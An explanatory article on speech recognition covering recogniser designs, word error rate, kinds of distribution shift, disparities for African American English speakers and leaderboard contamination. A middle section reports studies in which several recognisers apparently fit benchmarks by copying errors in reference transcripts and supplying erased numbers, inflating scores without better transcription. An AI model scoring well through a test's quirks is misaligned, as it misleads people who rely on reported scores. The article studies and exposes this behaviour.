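# Speech recognition's deployment failures and what they show about distribution shift

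## How speech recognisers learn and how their data can shift

In automatic speech recognition (ASR), a trained model, or recogniser, converts recorded speech into text. People use it for dictation, captions, telephone menus, voice assistants and medical notes. A system from 1952 could recognise digits spoken by one person. By 2017 a Microsoft system made about as few errors as professional transcribers on Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone conversations.

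Such results usually come from test recordings that resemble the training recordings, but speech in daily use often differs from both. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) brings together more than 400 studies and describes recognisers that make more errors for speakers of African American English, second-language speakers and people who stutter. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The term covers several different things, which are easier to tell apart once it is clear how a recogniser turns sound into words.

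### One utterance, four designs

Suppose someone takes two seconds to say "I see the knife by the kitchen sink" into a phone. A recogniser first cuts the sound into short overlapping slices, or frames. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). Two seconds of speech give about 200 frames, and nothing in the audio marks which frames belong to which word.

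The task is to find the word sequence $W$ that is most probable given the audio $X$. Bayes' rule splits it in two:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(W \mid X) = \arg\max_W P(X \mid W)\,P(W)$$

$P(X \mid W)$ measures how well the sound fits the words. $P(W)$ is the language prior, which measures how likely the words are without considering the audio. "See" and "sea" sound the same, so only the prior can separate them, and it does so easily because hardly anyone writes "I sea the knife". The four designs differ largely in where this prior comes from.

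The oldest kind of recogniser keeps its acoustic and language models separate. The acoustic model maps frames to phones, the individual sounds of speech. A pronunciation lexicon, compiled by hand, maps phones to words, so that the sounds n, ay and f become "knife". The language model then scores whole word sequences. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) lists training these parts separately as a drawback. But the separation also lets engineers train the language model on any text, with or without audio, and replace it when the recogniser moves to a new subject. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, consider it unclear whether the split reduces or improves accuracy.

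The second design needs no lexicon. A neural network, the encoder, turns the frames into a sequence of vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, and a final layer gives each vector a probability for every letter and for an extra blank symbol. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is the training loss that makes this work without anyone marking where each letter falls. Prabhavalkar and colleagues illustrate it with the word "see" spread over ten encoder outputs. One valid alignment is s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank. Merge the neighbouring repeats, drop the blanks, and "see" remains; the blank in the middle is what preserves the double letter. Many other alignments reduce to the same word, and CTC adds up the probabilities of all of them:

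$$P(C \mid X) = \sum_{A} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $C$ is the text, $A$ runs over its valid alignments and $a_t$ is the symbol at step $t$. Training raises this sum for the reference transcript, which is the human transcript of the recording. The product relies on the strong assumption that, given the encoder's vector at one step, the symbol there does not depend on the symbols at other steps. A plain CTC model therefore has no separate part that makes "see" more likely after "I", and *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) notes that such systems often need an external language model to be competitive.

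In an encoder-decoder, the third design, a second network writes the transcript piece by piece. Before each piece the decoder computes weights over the encoder's vectors, so that the relevant stretch of audio counts most, and it also takes in the text so far:

$$P(C \mid X) = \prod_{i} P(c_i \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1}, H)$$

with $H$ for the encoder's whole output. After "I", such a decoder favours "see" because the training transcripts did. Whisper has this design, and Radford and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of audio with matching transcripts from the internet. They also report a small accident that shows the prior at work. Early versions tended to write plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking, since many internet transcripts name the speaker and thirty seconds of audio rarely reveal who it is. A short round of further training on transcripts without speaker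 names removed the behaviour. Prabhavalkar and colleagues point to a limit of models like this: their prior can come only from the transcripts of the training audio, a far smaller body of text than the written language offers.

The fourth design avoids that limit by using a pretrained large language model as the decoder. An audio encoder produces vectors, a small connecting network converts them into the form in which the language model normally receives text, and the language model writes the transcript. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a system whose encoder emits 12.5 vectors per second, so the sentence about the knife becomes 25 vectors. The formula is much the same as for the encoder-decoder, but the decoder has learned from vast amounts of text before it is trained on any audio.

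A recent example is Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR, from October 2026. According to the *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), its developers trained the connecting network and the language model on about 20 million hours of data while holding the audio encoder fixed, and they say the language model's world knowledge helps to resolve homophones and ambiguous names. In a later stage they rebalanced the languages and Chinese dialects in the data. They also ran a second recogniser over the recordings and dropped every sample where its output differed from the existing transcript by more than about 30 errors per 100 words. This is a sensible way to remove bad transcripts, but it could in principle also remove good transcripts of accents that the second recogniser handles badly, leaving even less data for accents that are already scarce.

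### Word error rate

Researchers score a recogniser by comparing its output with the reference transcript. A program lines up the two texts so that the fewest possible edits turn one into the other, then counts substituted words ($S$), deleted words ($D$) and inserted words ($I$). With $N$ words in the reference, the word error rate (WER) is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose the recogniser returns "I can see a knife by kitchen sink":

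| Reference | I | | see | the | knife | by | the | kitchen | sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | I | can | see | a | knife | by | | kitchen | sink |
| Error | | insertion | | substitution | | | deletion | | |

There are three errors against eight reference words, so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. Substitutions and deletions together can never outnumber the reference words, but there is no limit on insertions. If a caller says "yes" and the transcript reads "yes I see", two insertions against one reference word give a WER of 200%. Hallucination, where the recogniser invents fluent text, can raise the WER in this way.

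WER gives every word the same weight. The output above keeps the meaning but scores 37.5%, while "I see the night by the kitchen sink" gets a lower error rate of 12.5% despite losing the object the speaker was talking about. WER also counts differences of format, such as "zero" against "0", as errors unless someone standardises both texts first. Radford and colleagues wrote a program that does this, which cut WER by up to 50% on several datasets, but they warned that it might be fitted too closely to Whisper's own style.

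A close relative of that program now standardises text for a widely used public ranking, described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). As of March 2026, the best system on short English recordings, an encoder-decoder model, had an average WER of 5.42%, and a system with a language-model decoder had 5.52%. The best CTC model ranked 34th at 7.40% but processed audio about five times as fast as the leader. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) allows a closer comparison because it puts either a single CTC layer or a full decoder on top of the same kind of speech encoder. On the leaderboard, the larger CTC version has a WER of 5.84% on five European languages, and its counterpart with a decoder has 4.39%. The decoder therefore improves accuracy, but all these figures are averages over public test sets.

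### Training by average loss

Training needs a number to make smaller. For a recogniser this is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference transcript: near zero when the model is confident and right, large when it gives the right words little chance. Ideally the modeller would minimise the expected loss over all speech the model will ever meet. Nobody has that data, so the modeller minimises the average over $n$ training examples instead, as the thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out:

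$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_\theta(x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a recording, $y_i$ its transcript, $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters and $\ell$ the loss. This average is a good stand-in for the real goal as long as the training examples come from the same distribution as the speech the recogniser is used on.

Averaging the loss over recordings also builds in a weighting that perhaps nobody chose. If 1% of the recordings come from speakers with a certain accent, they supply 1% of the terms in the average. Suppose the loss is at first the same for everyone. Halving it for the rare accent then lowers the average by half a percent, as does cutting it by about half a percent for everybody else. Training can still reduce the loss for the rare accent, because a high loss raises the average and much of what a model learns from one group of speakers helps with another. But when a change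 would help one group and hurt the other, the common speech contributes 99 terms for every one from the rare accent. Researchers have tried to correct this by weighting groups differently during training.

### Three kinds of shift

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) lists accents, subject matter, background noise and speaking style as natural sources of shift in speech. Theorists sort shifts by which part of the probability distribution changes. The distribution of the training data factors as $p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often each recording $x$ occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ is how likely transcript $y$ is to be right for it.

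In covariate shift, the inputs change, so $p(x)$ becomes $q(x)$, while the right output for any given input stays the same. For example, a recogniser that learned from audiobooks may run on a phone next to a running tap, which changes the sound but not the correct transcript. The effect can be large. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested a CTC model that had learned to transcribe from 960 hours of audiobooks. Its error rate was 1.79% on other audiobook recordings and 32.15% on Fair-Speech, a set of prompts that US speakers read aloud into mobile devices. They attribute the increase to the mismatch in recordings, although the speakers and sentences also differed.

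To separate such causes, Raissi, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2025) changed the words while holding the acoustics nearly fixed in *Analysis of Domain Shift across ASR Architectures*. They trained several recognisers on audiobooks, then tested them on biomedical text read by a speech synthesiser that was also trained on audiobooks. Every recogniser used a language model for the new subject. The WER of the best system of the older, separate kind rose from 4.6% on synthetic audiobook sentences to 8.5% on one biomedical set, while an encoder-decoder's rose from 4.3% to 12.1%. Two transducers (relatives of CTC that also condition on earlier output) ended at 9.6% and 15.6%. The better one output phones and conditioned only on the last one, while the worse one output fragments of words and conditioned on all its previous output. Raissi and colleagues conclude that such choices matter more than the type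 of decoder. They suspect that the weaker models had learned a stronger prior from the audiobook transcripts, but they did not measure it.

Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, meaning that the same input now has a different correct output. For example, a court may want every "um" and false start transcribed, while a captioning service wants them removed, so the correct transcript of a recording depends on the customer. Transcription rules differ in the same way between public test sets, which is one reason Srivastav and colleagues strip filler words before computing WER.

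Subpopulation shift concerns proportions. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying shifts, treat all data as a mixture of domains, such as regions or groups of speakers:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

Each $P_d$ stays the same, and only the weights $q_d$ change. If Glaswegian speakers supply 2% of the training audio and a Glasgow call centre then adopts the recogniser, Glaswegian speech will make up a much larger share of its input than it did in training, but it won't be a new kind of speech. Koh and colleagues propose judging a model in this setting by its performance on the group it handles worst.

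An unfamiliar accent can count as covariate shift or concept shift, depending on how much of the audio $x$ includes. The accent brings vowels and rhythms that were rare in training, but the correct transcript is still whatever the speaker said, which looks like covariate shift. However, many people in the southern United States pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike, so a sound that always meant "pin" in the training data may now mean "pen". If $x$ is one syllable, this is concept shift, because the right answer for the same input has changed. If $x$ is the whole recording, the accent is audible in it, and the rule "from a speaker like this, that sound may be either word" can hold in both datasets, in which case the shift is covariate.

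The type of shift also depends on the training data. The case is subpopulation shift if the data include a few such speakers, and a new domain if they include none, in the terms of Koh and colleagues, who grant that a domain which is present but very rare fits neither description cleanly. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for some of the confusion. Where test inputs lie outside everything the training data cover, the training distribution does not determine a right answer, so the usual measure of concept shift can take any value.

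The internal activity of speech recognisers gives some evidence that accent is not just another kind of noise. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) describes simple classifiers trained to identify one of eight accent groups from the activity in each layer of an encoder. In a CTC model, their accuracy peaked at up to 97% in the middle layers and was still 70% in the last layer, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Distortions of the recording were easiest to detect in the first layer. Two of the eight groups came from other collections with different recording conditions, so the classifiers may have partly detected those conditions rather than accent. More generally, Lin and colleagues note that words, accent and speaker identity share one continuous signal, so nobody can delete the accent from a recording as they would delete a word from a text.

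### How an average hides a group

Whatever the cause of a group's errors, a single WER may barely register them. Total errors are the sum of each group's errors, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

$$\text{WER} = \sum_g w_g \,\text{WER}_g$$

where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the reference words. Take a test set in which a majority speaks 95% of the words and has a WER of 5%, and a minority speaks 5% of the words and has a WER of 30%. The average is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 30 = 6.25%. Now a new version of the recogniser brings the majority down to 4% and the minority up to 40%. The average becomes 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 5.8%. By the headline number the new version is better, although the minority now loses two words in five. At these shares, one point gained by the majority makes up for nineteen points lost by the minority.

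Which version is better also depends on who uses the product. If the two groups speak equally much, the old version has an average error rate of 17.5% and the new one 22%. The new version has the lower average only when the minority group speaks less than one in eleven of the words. Only measuring each group's error rate separately, which is called disaggregated evaluation, would have revealed this before release.

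## Why low benchmark error did not predict error in use

### Human parity on telephone calls

An average error rate can mislead even when a recogniser does well on every group in a test set, because the test set may differ from the speech a product receives. The best-known case began in 2016. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, by Wayne Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft, compared professional transcribers with the team's own recogniser on American telephone calls. On the Switchboard calls, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, the transcribers had a WER of 5.9% and the system 5.8%. On the CallHome calls, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, the figures were 11.3% and 11.0%.

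George Saon and colleagues at IBM doubted the human error rates and measured them again. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), their transcribers had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, while IBM's recogniser had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%. Microsoft matched the 5.1% on Switchboard later that year. On CallHome's calls between friends, though, IBM's recogniser still made about 50% more errors than the transcribers. The human error rate on CallHome had also fallen by 40% between the two papers, so "human parity" depended on who transcribed the calls and how carefully, as well as on the calls themselves.

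For *WER We Are and WER We Think We Are* (2020), Piotr Szymański and colleagues tested three commercial recognisers on a private collection of real, spontaneous conversations and on a public telephone benchmark. The error rates were significantly higher than the best published ones. Differences between the systems may explain part of the gap, because research teams built the record-setting systems for the benchmark, while the commercial products had to serve everybody. This distinction matters little to customers, who buy the commercial products.

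Tatiana Likhomanenko and colleagues took a more controlled approach in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, also from 2020. They trained acoustic models on one public collection at a time and tested them on the others to see whether good performance carried over. Adding noise and echo to the training audio generally helped across collections. The average word error rate (WER) over enough different test sets was a good guide to the WER on noisy real-world recordings, while the WER on a single benchmark was not. Some of the error across collections came only from different spelling conventions.

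### When one test predicts another

Work on image classifiers gives a way to say how much a familiar test reveals about new data. Suppose many models have taken both a familiar test and a new one. A curve fitted through their results gives the accuracy $\beta(a)$ that a model with familiar accuracy $a$ usually has on the new data. Rohan Taori and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, from 2020, define a model's effective robustness as its accuracy on the new data beyond that expectation:

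$$\rho = a_{\text{new}} - \beta(a_{\text{familiar}})$$

If models that score 90% on the familiar test usually score 75% on the new one, a model that scores 90% and 83% has an effective robustness of 8 percentage points. This number depends on which models were used to fit the curve that predicts accuracy on the new test from accuracy on the familiar one. A model can also become more accurate on new data without gaining any effective robustness, if it improves only as much as the curve predicts from its higher accuracy on the familiar test.

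In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues tested how well image models' accuracy on familiar data predicts their accuracy on new data. Their image collections included satellite pictures and photographs from wildlife cameras. In many cases, accuracy on familiar data predicted accuracy on new data very well across different architectures, training set sizes and training times. The correlation was weaker for some artificial distortions and for tissue images from different hospitals.

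They offer a simple model of why the line appears. Take two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, whose inputs scatter around the points $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length one is right with probability $\Phi(\theta \cdot \mu / \sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the new data multiply the distance between the classes by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$. The new accuracy is $\Phi\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\theta \cdot \mu / \sigma\big)$, so

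$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{familiar}})$$

The relation no longer depends on the classifier $\theta$. If the spread doubles and the distance stays the same, every classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 84.1%, and every classifier with 84.1% falls to 69.1%, whatever features it relies on. But if the spread grows in only some directions, classifiers that rely on those directions lose more accuracy than others, so two models with the same accuracy on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data. An unfamiliar accent is plausibly the second kind of shift for speech recognisers, because it changes some vowels and leaves much of the signal unchanged, and some recognisers have been trained on far more examples of those vowels than others.

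For speech, the clearest evidence that equal scores can come apart is a comparison in the Whisper paper. Radford and colleagues set Whisper beside a version of wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that had learned from unlabelled audio and then from the transcripts of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Both had a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's easier test set, and elsewhere they differed widely:

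| Test set | wav2vec 2.0, WER (%) | Whisper, WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean audiobooks | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| TED-LIUM, public talks | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| VoxPopuli, European Parliament | 17.9 | 7.3 |
| Switchboard, telephone calls | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| Common Voice, volunteers reading aloud | 29.9 | 9.0 |
| CORAAL, interviews with Black Americans | 35.6 | 16.2 |

Across the other test sets in the comparison, Whisper made 55% fewer errors than wav2vec 2.0 on average. Of the two models, only wav2vec 2.0 had been trained on LibriSpeech's training set, which comes from the same collection of audiobooks as its test set. Whisper's much broader training data probably account for most of the difference in errors.

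Radford and colleagues use the same point to explain the earlier parity claims. In 2015 a Baidu recogniser beat a human WER of 5.8% on LibriSpeech, and by 2021 the best system was at 1.4%, yet models trained on LibriSpeech remained far worse than people on other recordings. A person's score on LibriSpeech reflects general skill, because the person has usually had no practice with the dataset, whereas the model's score partly reflects familiarity gained from hundreds of hours of training on it.

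A familiar test is thus most informative for comparing models trained on similar data, provided that the new conditions are about equally hard for all of them. It is much less informative for comparing models trained on different data, and even less so if some of them have adapted to the test.

### Evidence that recognisers adapt to a test

A recogniser can adapt to a test if its language model was trained on the test transcripts. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech Is Often Flawed* (2025), Yuan Tseng and colleagues report that a substantial part of the LibriSpeech and Common Voice test sentences appears in public corpora of the kind used to train language-model decoders. They then compared recognisers built from language models that had and had not been trained on these sentences. The contaminated recognisers gave the seen transcripts significantly higher probabilities, but the WERs differed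 only slightly. Training on the test transcripts seems to help little when the recogniser also has the audio.

In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI, a voice AI company, found a larger effect that also appears in recognisers without a language-model decoder. They studied benchmark optimisation, meaning gains on a test that come from its peculiarities rather than from better transcription. They looked for places where the audio does not support the exact words of the reference transcript. A recogniser that relies on the sound should rarely reproduce those words, so frequent matches suggest that it is responding to something else in the recording. They ran three tests of this kind on 11 widely used open models.

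The probe with wrong references used VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches whose transcripts contain many mistakes. Four recognisers transcribed each test clip, and the researchers counted a reference as wrong wherever all four agreed on a different wording. They found 1,113 errors in 745 clips, affecting about 3% of the reference words. A set of human annotations also contained 93% of the recognisers' corrections. The six models with the lowest word error rate (WER) on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18% to 30% of the reference errors. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%.

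The four panel members are all in the group with low rates, so the method might favour them. To guard against this, the researchers scored each member only on errors that the other three had flagged. On errors that human annotators had marked, rates were higher for nearly every model, but the models fell into the same two groups, with rates of 38% to 52% for the six in the high group and 7% to 19% for the rest.

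Part of the lower WER comes directly from copying mistakes in the reference transcripts. If 3% of the reference words are wrong, reproducing 30% of those mistakes instead of 2% lowers the WER on VoxPopuli by roughly 0.03 × 0.28, or 0.8 percentage points. VoxPopuli is one of eight test sets in the main English average of the Open ASR Leaderboard, so the average falls by about 0.1 points, which is the gap between first and third place in the results that Srivastav and colleagues give for March 2026.

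*Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, a companion article by Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, describes a recording in which a speaker mentions a vote on more than one thousand six hundred amendments. The reference transcript has "more than 1 amendments". Four of the 11 models also wrote "1" or "one", although the phrase makes no sense and the correct number is clearly audible.

For the silenced-number probe, the researchers erased a number from the audio, along with every repetition of it in the same clip, and checked whether the model wrote it anyway. In the clip about the amendments they also silenced the year in "2011 draft budget", and one model supplied it. On LibriSpeech the highest recovery rates were around 40%. Some numbers are easy to guess from the sentence, so the researchers also calculated how far the remaining audio raises the probability of the missing number,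 compared with a completely silent clip:

$$\lambda(r) = \frac{\log p(r \mid x) - \log p(r \mid x_\varnothing)}{|r|}$$

Here $r$ is the missing number, $x$ the clip with the number erased, $x_\varnothing$ the silent clip and $|r|$ the number of characters in $r$. Cohere's Transcribe, the model that led the leaderboard in March, averaged 1.52 on real VoxPopuli clips. At that average, a four-character number such as 2011 is more than 400 times as probable with the erased clip as with the silent one. When a generic synthetic voice read the same sentences, the average fell to 0.54, which corresponds to a factor of roughly nine. The words around the gap were identical, so the difference must come from the sound of the recording. Synthetic speech does not lower the measure in general, since Whisper's average rose from 0.70 to 1.01.

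The results for silenced numbers are less uniform than those for wrong references. Cohere's model recovered 18.5% of them in a selection of VoxPopuli clips and 7.4% in new parliamentary recordings. But two others of the six models, NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen and IBM's Granite Speech, recovered slightly more in the new recordings than in the VoxPopuli clips.

The spelling probe uses words with two written forms and one pronunciation. VoxPopuli always has "Mr" and LibriSpeech has "Mister", while LibriSpeech contains both "anyone" and the older "any one". For each pair, the researchers measured how often a model matched the reference for each spelling and took the lower of the two rates as its score. A model that always uses one spelling scores 0, and one that picks at random is not expected to exceed 50%. Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50% on "Mr" and "Mister", and eight exceeded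 50% on "anyone" and "any one". This is perhaps the weakest probe on its own, because an old novel and a parliamentary speech differ in wording as well as sound, and a model with a good language prior could use the wording to choose the spelling.

### What sets the behaviour off

To find out what the models respond to, researchers used a speech synthesiser to repeat the same words in different voices. They cloned speakers from the VoxPopuli test set and from parliamentary sessions in June 2026, after all the models had been trained. In one clip, the speaker begins with "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript omits the thanks. Six models also omitted it when transcribing the original recording. Five did so with a clone of the same speaker, one with a clone of a 2026 speaker, and none with a generic voice.

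The models were also run on the real 2026 recordings, whose official transcripts contain the same kinds of mistakes, and on altered versions of the original clips. The table gives the percentage of errors in the reference transcripts that each of the six models reproduced, with Whisper for comparison.

| Model | VoxPopuli clip | New recordings from 2026 | Clip cut to the disputed words | Conversation appended | Internal direction removed |
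|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 12 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Granite Speech | 21 | 12 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Higgs Audio | 21 | 17 | 12 | 3 | – |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 19 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| Parakeet | 18 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 | – |

The new recordings contain different sentences, so small differences between those two columns mean little. Five of the six models reproduced fewer errors on the new recordings, but Microsoft's Phi-4 did not. Some models with low rates on VoxPopuli had higher rates on the new recordings, up to 14% for Kimi-Audio, which cannot have adapted to speeches given after its training. Some of the reproduced errors therefore seem to be ordinary mistakes, for instance where both the human transcriber and the model get a mumbled word wrong. The six models' rates on VoxPopuli should be compared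 with this background rate rather than with zero, and they are still noticeably higher.

The splicing test is stronger evidence because it leaves the disputed passage untouched. The researchers appended eight seconds of unrelated conversation to a VoxPopuli clip after a short pause. Later speech should hardly affect how a recogniser transcribes an earlier, clearly audible phrase, yet five of the six models reproduced far fewer errors. Appending another VoxPopuli clip made no difference. Conversely, when the researchers added VoxPopuli audio to cloned speech from the 2026 speakers, the same five models reproduced between 4 and 10 percentage points more errors than with other added speech. The error rate of the sixth model, Granite, barely changed in either case.

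Moderate noise nearly removed the behaviour in Canary-Qwen, Parakeet and Higgs Audio, but the behaviour persisted in Cohere's model, Granite and Phi-4. Developers often make new benchmarks by adding noise or echo to old recordings, and such a benchmark would still have part of the problem for the last three models.

For the steering test, the researchers made two versions of 22 of the new parliamentary clips, one followed by VoxPopuli audio and the other by an audiobook. They averaged the encoder's activity over only the original clip in each version, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activity space that marks the presence of VoxPopuli audio nearby. Removing this direction at a single layer almost eliminated the copied errors in Cohere's model, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet, and reduced them in Granite. Adding it to speech in a generic voice raised the rate of these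 errors in the same models, for example from 1% to 11% in Canary-Qwen. Random directions of equal size had no such effect. The method failed in Phi-4, and it damaged Higgs Audio's transcripts too much for a fair test.

On the clips with flagged errors, removing the direction raised the word error rate against the original references but lowered it by 25% to 40% against the corrected ones, so the models' benchmark score got worse even though the models became more accurate.

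Other tests confirm that the models often have the right words available. Phi-4 never included the opening thanks when it transcribed a set of such clips, but it included them in 61% of cases when asked to translate the same audio into Spanish. Replacing the encoder's output for the affected stretch often restored the correct text where the reference had wrongly added words, but did not help where the reference had left words out. This suggests that the decoder omits those words even when the encoder represents them well.

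Outside the benchmark, the six models mostly wrote what the speaker said, and Lebryk and colleagues argue that benchmark optimisation can inflate a model's score without changing its general ability. It can therefore explain why a score overstates a model's ability, but it does not by itself explain high error rates for particular speakers.

### How the behaviour might arise

The results do not support the obvious explanation, which is overlap between training and test data. In the version of VoxPopuli that most developers download, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training set. If models had memorised those voices, they should reproduce more reference errors for them, but the pooled rate for the six models was 22% for these speakers and 26% for the others. Silenced numbers also showed no difference between the two groups.

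It is unclear why the behaviour extends to test speakers who are absent from the official training set but weakens for speakers recorded in 2026. The models may respond to something the older recordings share, such as microphones, audio compression or the sound of the chamber, which a cloned voice may also reproduce. Nobody has tested this directly. A model could also learn from VoxPopuli's training transcripts to omit opening thanks, without any exposure to the test set. That would be ordinary learning from flawed data, but it would not easily explain recovered numbers.

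Lebryk and colleagues suggest other possible explanations. Developers may choose among versions of a model by their benchmark scores, or test data may have leaked into training by some other route. The researchers also note that most of the models with high rates were trained on less than 1 million hours of audio, while Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, which has a low rate, was trained on about 40 million. The amount of data could matter because a benchmark's own training set makes up a larger share of a smaller collection. But the 11 models differ in many other respects, so comparing them can't establish that the amount of data is the cause, and most developers don't publish enough about their data for outsiders to check.

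Hume AI, the company behind the study of benchmark optimisation, also has a stake in the subject because it publishes a competing set of tests. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests as exposing failures with accents, emotional speech, noise and conversation that clean-speech benchmarks miss. The company recommends tests of this kind to people choosing a recogniser. However, the study's scripts and model outputs are public, so others can repeat its main measurements.

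### Private recordings on the Open ASR Leaderboard

The operators of the Open ASR Leaderboard, run from the AI platform Hugging Face, had already conceded that they could not rule out contamination. Their first defence was to use varied test sets. Srivastav and colleagues explain that an unusually good score on one test set stands out against scores on the others, and that every track includes a dataset whose licence forbids commercial use, which should discourage companies from training on it.

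In May 2026, the Open ASR Leaderboard added recordings that developers cannot download. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes about 30 hours of read and spontaneous English from two suppliers, Appen and DataoceanAI, with American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian accents. Hugging Face runs the models itself and publishes only combined scores, such as one for all American speech and one for all other accents, to prevent developers from tuning a model to a single accent or supplier. This also means users cannot see whether a model does worse for Indian speakers than for Australians.

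A researcher commenting on the announcement pointed out that both suppliers also sell speech data to companies that train recognisers. Hugging Face has asked the suppliers not to sell the test recordings, but acknowledges that similar data from the same supplier could still give a model an advantage. It relies on having two suppliers to offset this advantage, and leaves the private recordings out of the default average.

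Including the private recordings changes the order of the models. According to Appen (2026), Granite Speech led the public ranking in May with an average WER of 5.33%, and Zoom's Scribe was fourth. With the private recordings included, Scribe rose to first with 6.24% and Granite fell to second. On the private recordings alone, the larger version of Qwen3-ASR led with 8.46%, followed by a commercial model from AssemblyAI that had been outside the public top ten in March. Appen takes such shifts as a sign that public scores overstate how well some models generalise. That may be right, and the smaller Qwen3-ASR's low rate of copying reference errors offers some support. But the private recordings also contain a different mix of accents and spontaneous speech, so the order could have changed even if no model had adapted to the public tests.

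After the Hume study in August, the leaderboard added a "Benchmark fitting" page, which Lebryk and colleagues wrote about with Hugging Face's Eric Bezzam. The page lists each model's rate of copied VoxPopuli errors and its rate of spelling switches across the public test sets. These rates help buyers judge how far to trust a low WER.

Two further additions widened what the leaderboard measures. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026), written with staff of the company Liva AI, announced test data in November for two accents that the earlier private recordings lacked. In December, the leaderboard added 300 workplace recordings from the company Besimple AI, containing 1,482 values, such as phone numbers, file paths and commands, that must be transcribed exactly. Zhong and Bezzam (2026) report in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* that Whisper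 large-v3 and a version of Parakeet both had a WER near 10% on these recordings, but Whisper's transcripts preserved 87% of the values and Parakeet's 79%, as judged by a language model.

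## Accents and dialects: errors of sound and errors of wording

An unfamiliar dialect can raise a recogniser's error rate in two ways. Its vowels and consonants may sound like those of other words in the training data, or its vocabulary and grammar may be so unlikely under the language prior that the recogniser writes something more common. Learning a new pronunciation requires recordings, but a separate language model can learn new wording from text alone. Much of the research on which problem is larger starts from one audit of American speech.

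### The 2020 audit

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The interviews with Black speakers belong to CORAAL, a research collection of African American English, and come from Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural and almost entirely Black community in North Carolina. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and rural Humboldt County, both in California.

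The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee speaks. They matched the two groups by age, gender and snippet length, which left 2,141 snippets from each group and 19.8 hours of audio in total. Averaged over the five systems, the WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser made the fewest errors, with rates of 27% and 15%, and Apple's made the most, with 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest error rate, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women.

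The gap is wider still in the share of unusable transcripts, which Koenecke and colleagues defined as those with a WER above 50%. That share was 23% for the Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% for the white speakers' snippets.

Error rates also differed by place, with a median of 38% in Princeville and 31% in Washington but only 20% in Rochester, close to Sacramento's 18% and Humboldt's 15%. To find out why Rochester's rate was so low, a linguist listened to 50 snippets from each of the three CORAAL sites and counted the features of African American English. Dividing the count by the number of words gives the dialect density.

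One Princeville speaker said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." Three features of this sentence concern sound. The speaker drops the last consonant of "at", begins "that" with something like a d, and turns the r of "Enterprise" into a vowel. The other two are grammatical, the missing plural -s on "name" and the use of "done" to mark the change as completed. Five features in 13 words give a density of 0.38.

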